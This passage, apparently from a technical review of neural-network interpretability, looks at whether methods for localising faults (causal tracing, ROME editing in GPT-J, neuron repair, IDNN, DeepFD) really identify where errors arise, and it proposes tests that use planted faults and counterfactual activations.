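Many studies check a location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activations and the probability of "Seattle".
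2. Add noise to the words "The Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations around one layer, and see how much of the probability returns.

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

In this example the probability fell from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

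Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

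The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. In every other layer tested, edits reached at least 96% of the maximum possible improvement on average, so there was little other variation to explain. But this strengthens the main point, because if an edit works in almost any layer, its success in one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. In a version of the task designed to resemble tracing, the tracing effect predicted success somewhat, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing effect.

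These experiments compared layers of a language model, not individual neurons in a classifier, but they give a reason to test a repair by making the same edit elsewhere in the model. Sun and colleagues did this by adjusting the neurons they had flagged, then the same number of random neurons, then the neurons with the lowest scores. The table shows how much the unwanted behaviour changed in each case.

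| | Flagged neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image network | −99.12% | −0.51% | −0.05% |
| Errors on deliberately altered images | −95.00% | −0.48% | −0.66% |
| Racial bias in predicting income | −90.80% | −36.36% | −16.67% |

The location mattered a great deal for the backdoor and the altered images, but less for the racial bias, where random neurons achieved 40% of the reduction. The income network is probably much smaller than the image network, so a random choice may include some of the important neurons. Or the bias may be spread more widely than a planted backdoor.

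Bias, as measured here, might also be easy to reduce. The measure compares the distribution of predictions between groups, so a network that gave everyone the same answer would have no bias. A search for new weights can therefore reduce measured bias by weakening the network's use of other information, in any neurons. Accuracy fell by 2.37% with the flagged neurons and 1.54% with random ones, so this may be part of the explanation, but not necessarily a large part.

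### Is there a smallest responsible set?

IDNN, a debugging method from 2024, looks for the smallest set of neurons that can be frozen at fixed values to remove an unwanted behaviour. Freezing doesn't change any weights, so an improvement can't come from retuning the neurons to compensate for a fault elsewhere. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, IDNN reduced unfairness by 68.36% on average across five tests on income and credit data, while accuracy fell by 3.97%. Their own method, which searches for new weights, reduced unfairness by 78.05% and accuracy by 1.84%.

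That shows that a small set can be enough to change the behaviour, but not that it is the only such set. Suppose the wrong class leads by 1.0 and three neurons each add 0.6 to that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 0.4, but removing any two corrects the answer. So there are three smallest sets, and a search that returns only one of them would leave out a neuron that contributes as much as the other two.

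The smallest set of neurons that repairs a fault may also leave out its source. If ten early neurons send bad signals through one later neuron, the smallest repair is to freeze the later one. That may be good enough for a developer who only wants to remove the behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the network learned it.

### Testing methods on known faults

The best way to check a method is to test it on a network with a fault in a known location. Researchers often plant spurious features, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds or the objects that Abid and colleagues paired with animals. They know which feature they planted, but not which neurons respond to it or how the network uses those neurons, because both depend on training. Similarly, Sun and colleagues know what their backdoor's trigger looks like, but they introduced the backdoor through further training,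 which could have changed any part of the network.

A developer can instead plant a fault in a chosen neuron. For example, they could take an accurate bird classifier, pick a neuron that feeds the decision layer, and increase its weight to the "landbird" output. Any new mistakes would then come from this change. A good method should rank the altered neuron first.

One could also add a decoy that copies the altered neuron's activation but has equal weights to both classes, so that it never affects the answer. DeepFault's formulas and NeuronTune's score would give both neurons the same score, whereas NeuroInspect would not flag the decoy. A decoy in an earlier layer would be a harder test, since no single weight there shows whether a neuron affects the answer.

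The study of misclassified trucks described earlier deliberately damaged chosen neurons, but it tested only whether the method identified the right part of the network. Natural faults are also likely to involve more neurons than a planted one, so a method would need to succeed on planted faults, but that wouldn't be enough to show that it works on natural ones.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* shows that an answer key of known faults can be too narrow. It compared four tools on 22 faulty programs, 13 with artificial faults and 9 from problems that developers had posted online. The tools searched for mistakes such as a wrong learning rate, not for faulty neurons.

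The researchers suspected that each program had more than one good fix. They started from the faulty version, changed one setting at a time, and trained every new version ten times. Any version at least as accurate as the known fix counted as an alternative fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for artificial faults and 28 for real ones. Accepting these as correct answers raised the recall of the best tool, DeepFD, from 0.31 to 0.61.

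Some of that increase came from the scoring method. The researchers compared each tool's output with all the accepted fixes and kept the highest recall, so even a random guess has more chances to match when more fixes are accepted. DeepFD usually names two to four of the five fault types it can recognise, which makes a match likely. DeepDiagnosis often names none, and its recall rose only from 0.15 to 0.20. Separating skill from chance would require scoring random guesses of the same length against the same lists of fixes.

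*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) also adds alternative repairs to the answer key for its real faults. Tests on neurons would need something similar, because if three neurons were interchangeable, a key that listed only two would penalise a method for finding the third.

### The minimum evidence for a causal claim

To claim that a set of neurons causes a kind of error, a study should show at least the following:

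1. On errors that played no part in the flagging, setting the neurons to their values from similar, correctly classified images gives the right answer. This should work more often than the same treatment of equally many neurons in the same layers, chosen to have a similar influence on the output.
2. On similar images that the network gets right, setting the neurons to their values from the errors produces the same wrong answer.
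3. The results hold when the researchers change the neurons together as well as one at a time, so that redundancy doesn't hide an effect.

A localisation claim, that the error arises in these neurons and not elsewhere, also requires showing that an equally thorough search for a repair in other neurons does clearly worse. Hase and colleagues' experiments show why a successful repair in one place is not enough evidence of this.

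The second requirement can settle cases that the first can't. For the introduction's gull in front of bamboo (bill 1.0, foliage 1.5, water 0), either lowering the foliage neuron or raising the water neuron corrected the answer. A gull against an empty sky has the same bill activation but no water or foliage activation. Its logits are 2.0 for waterbird and −1.0 for landbird, so the network classifies it correctly without any water. Raising the foliage neuron to 1.5 changes the logits to 0.5 and 2.0, which reproduces the error.

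The result still depends on the comparison image. A gull on water has logits of 3.5 and −1.5. Adding the foliage gives 2.0 and 1.5, and removing the water gives 2.0 and −1.0, so the network is still right after either change alone. Only both changes together produce the error, so the foliage neuron causes this error when there is no water in the picture.
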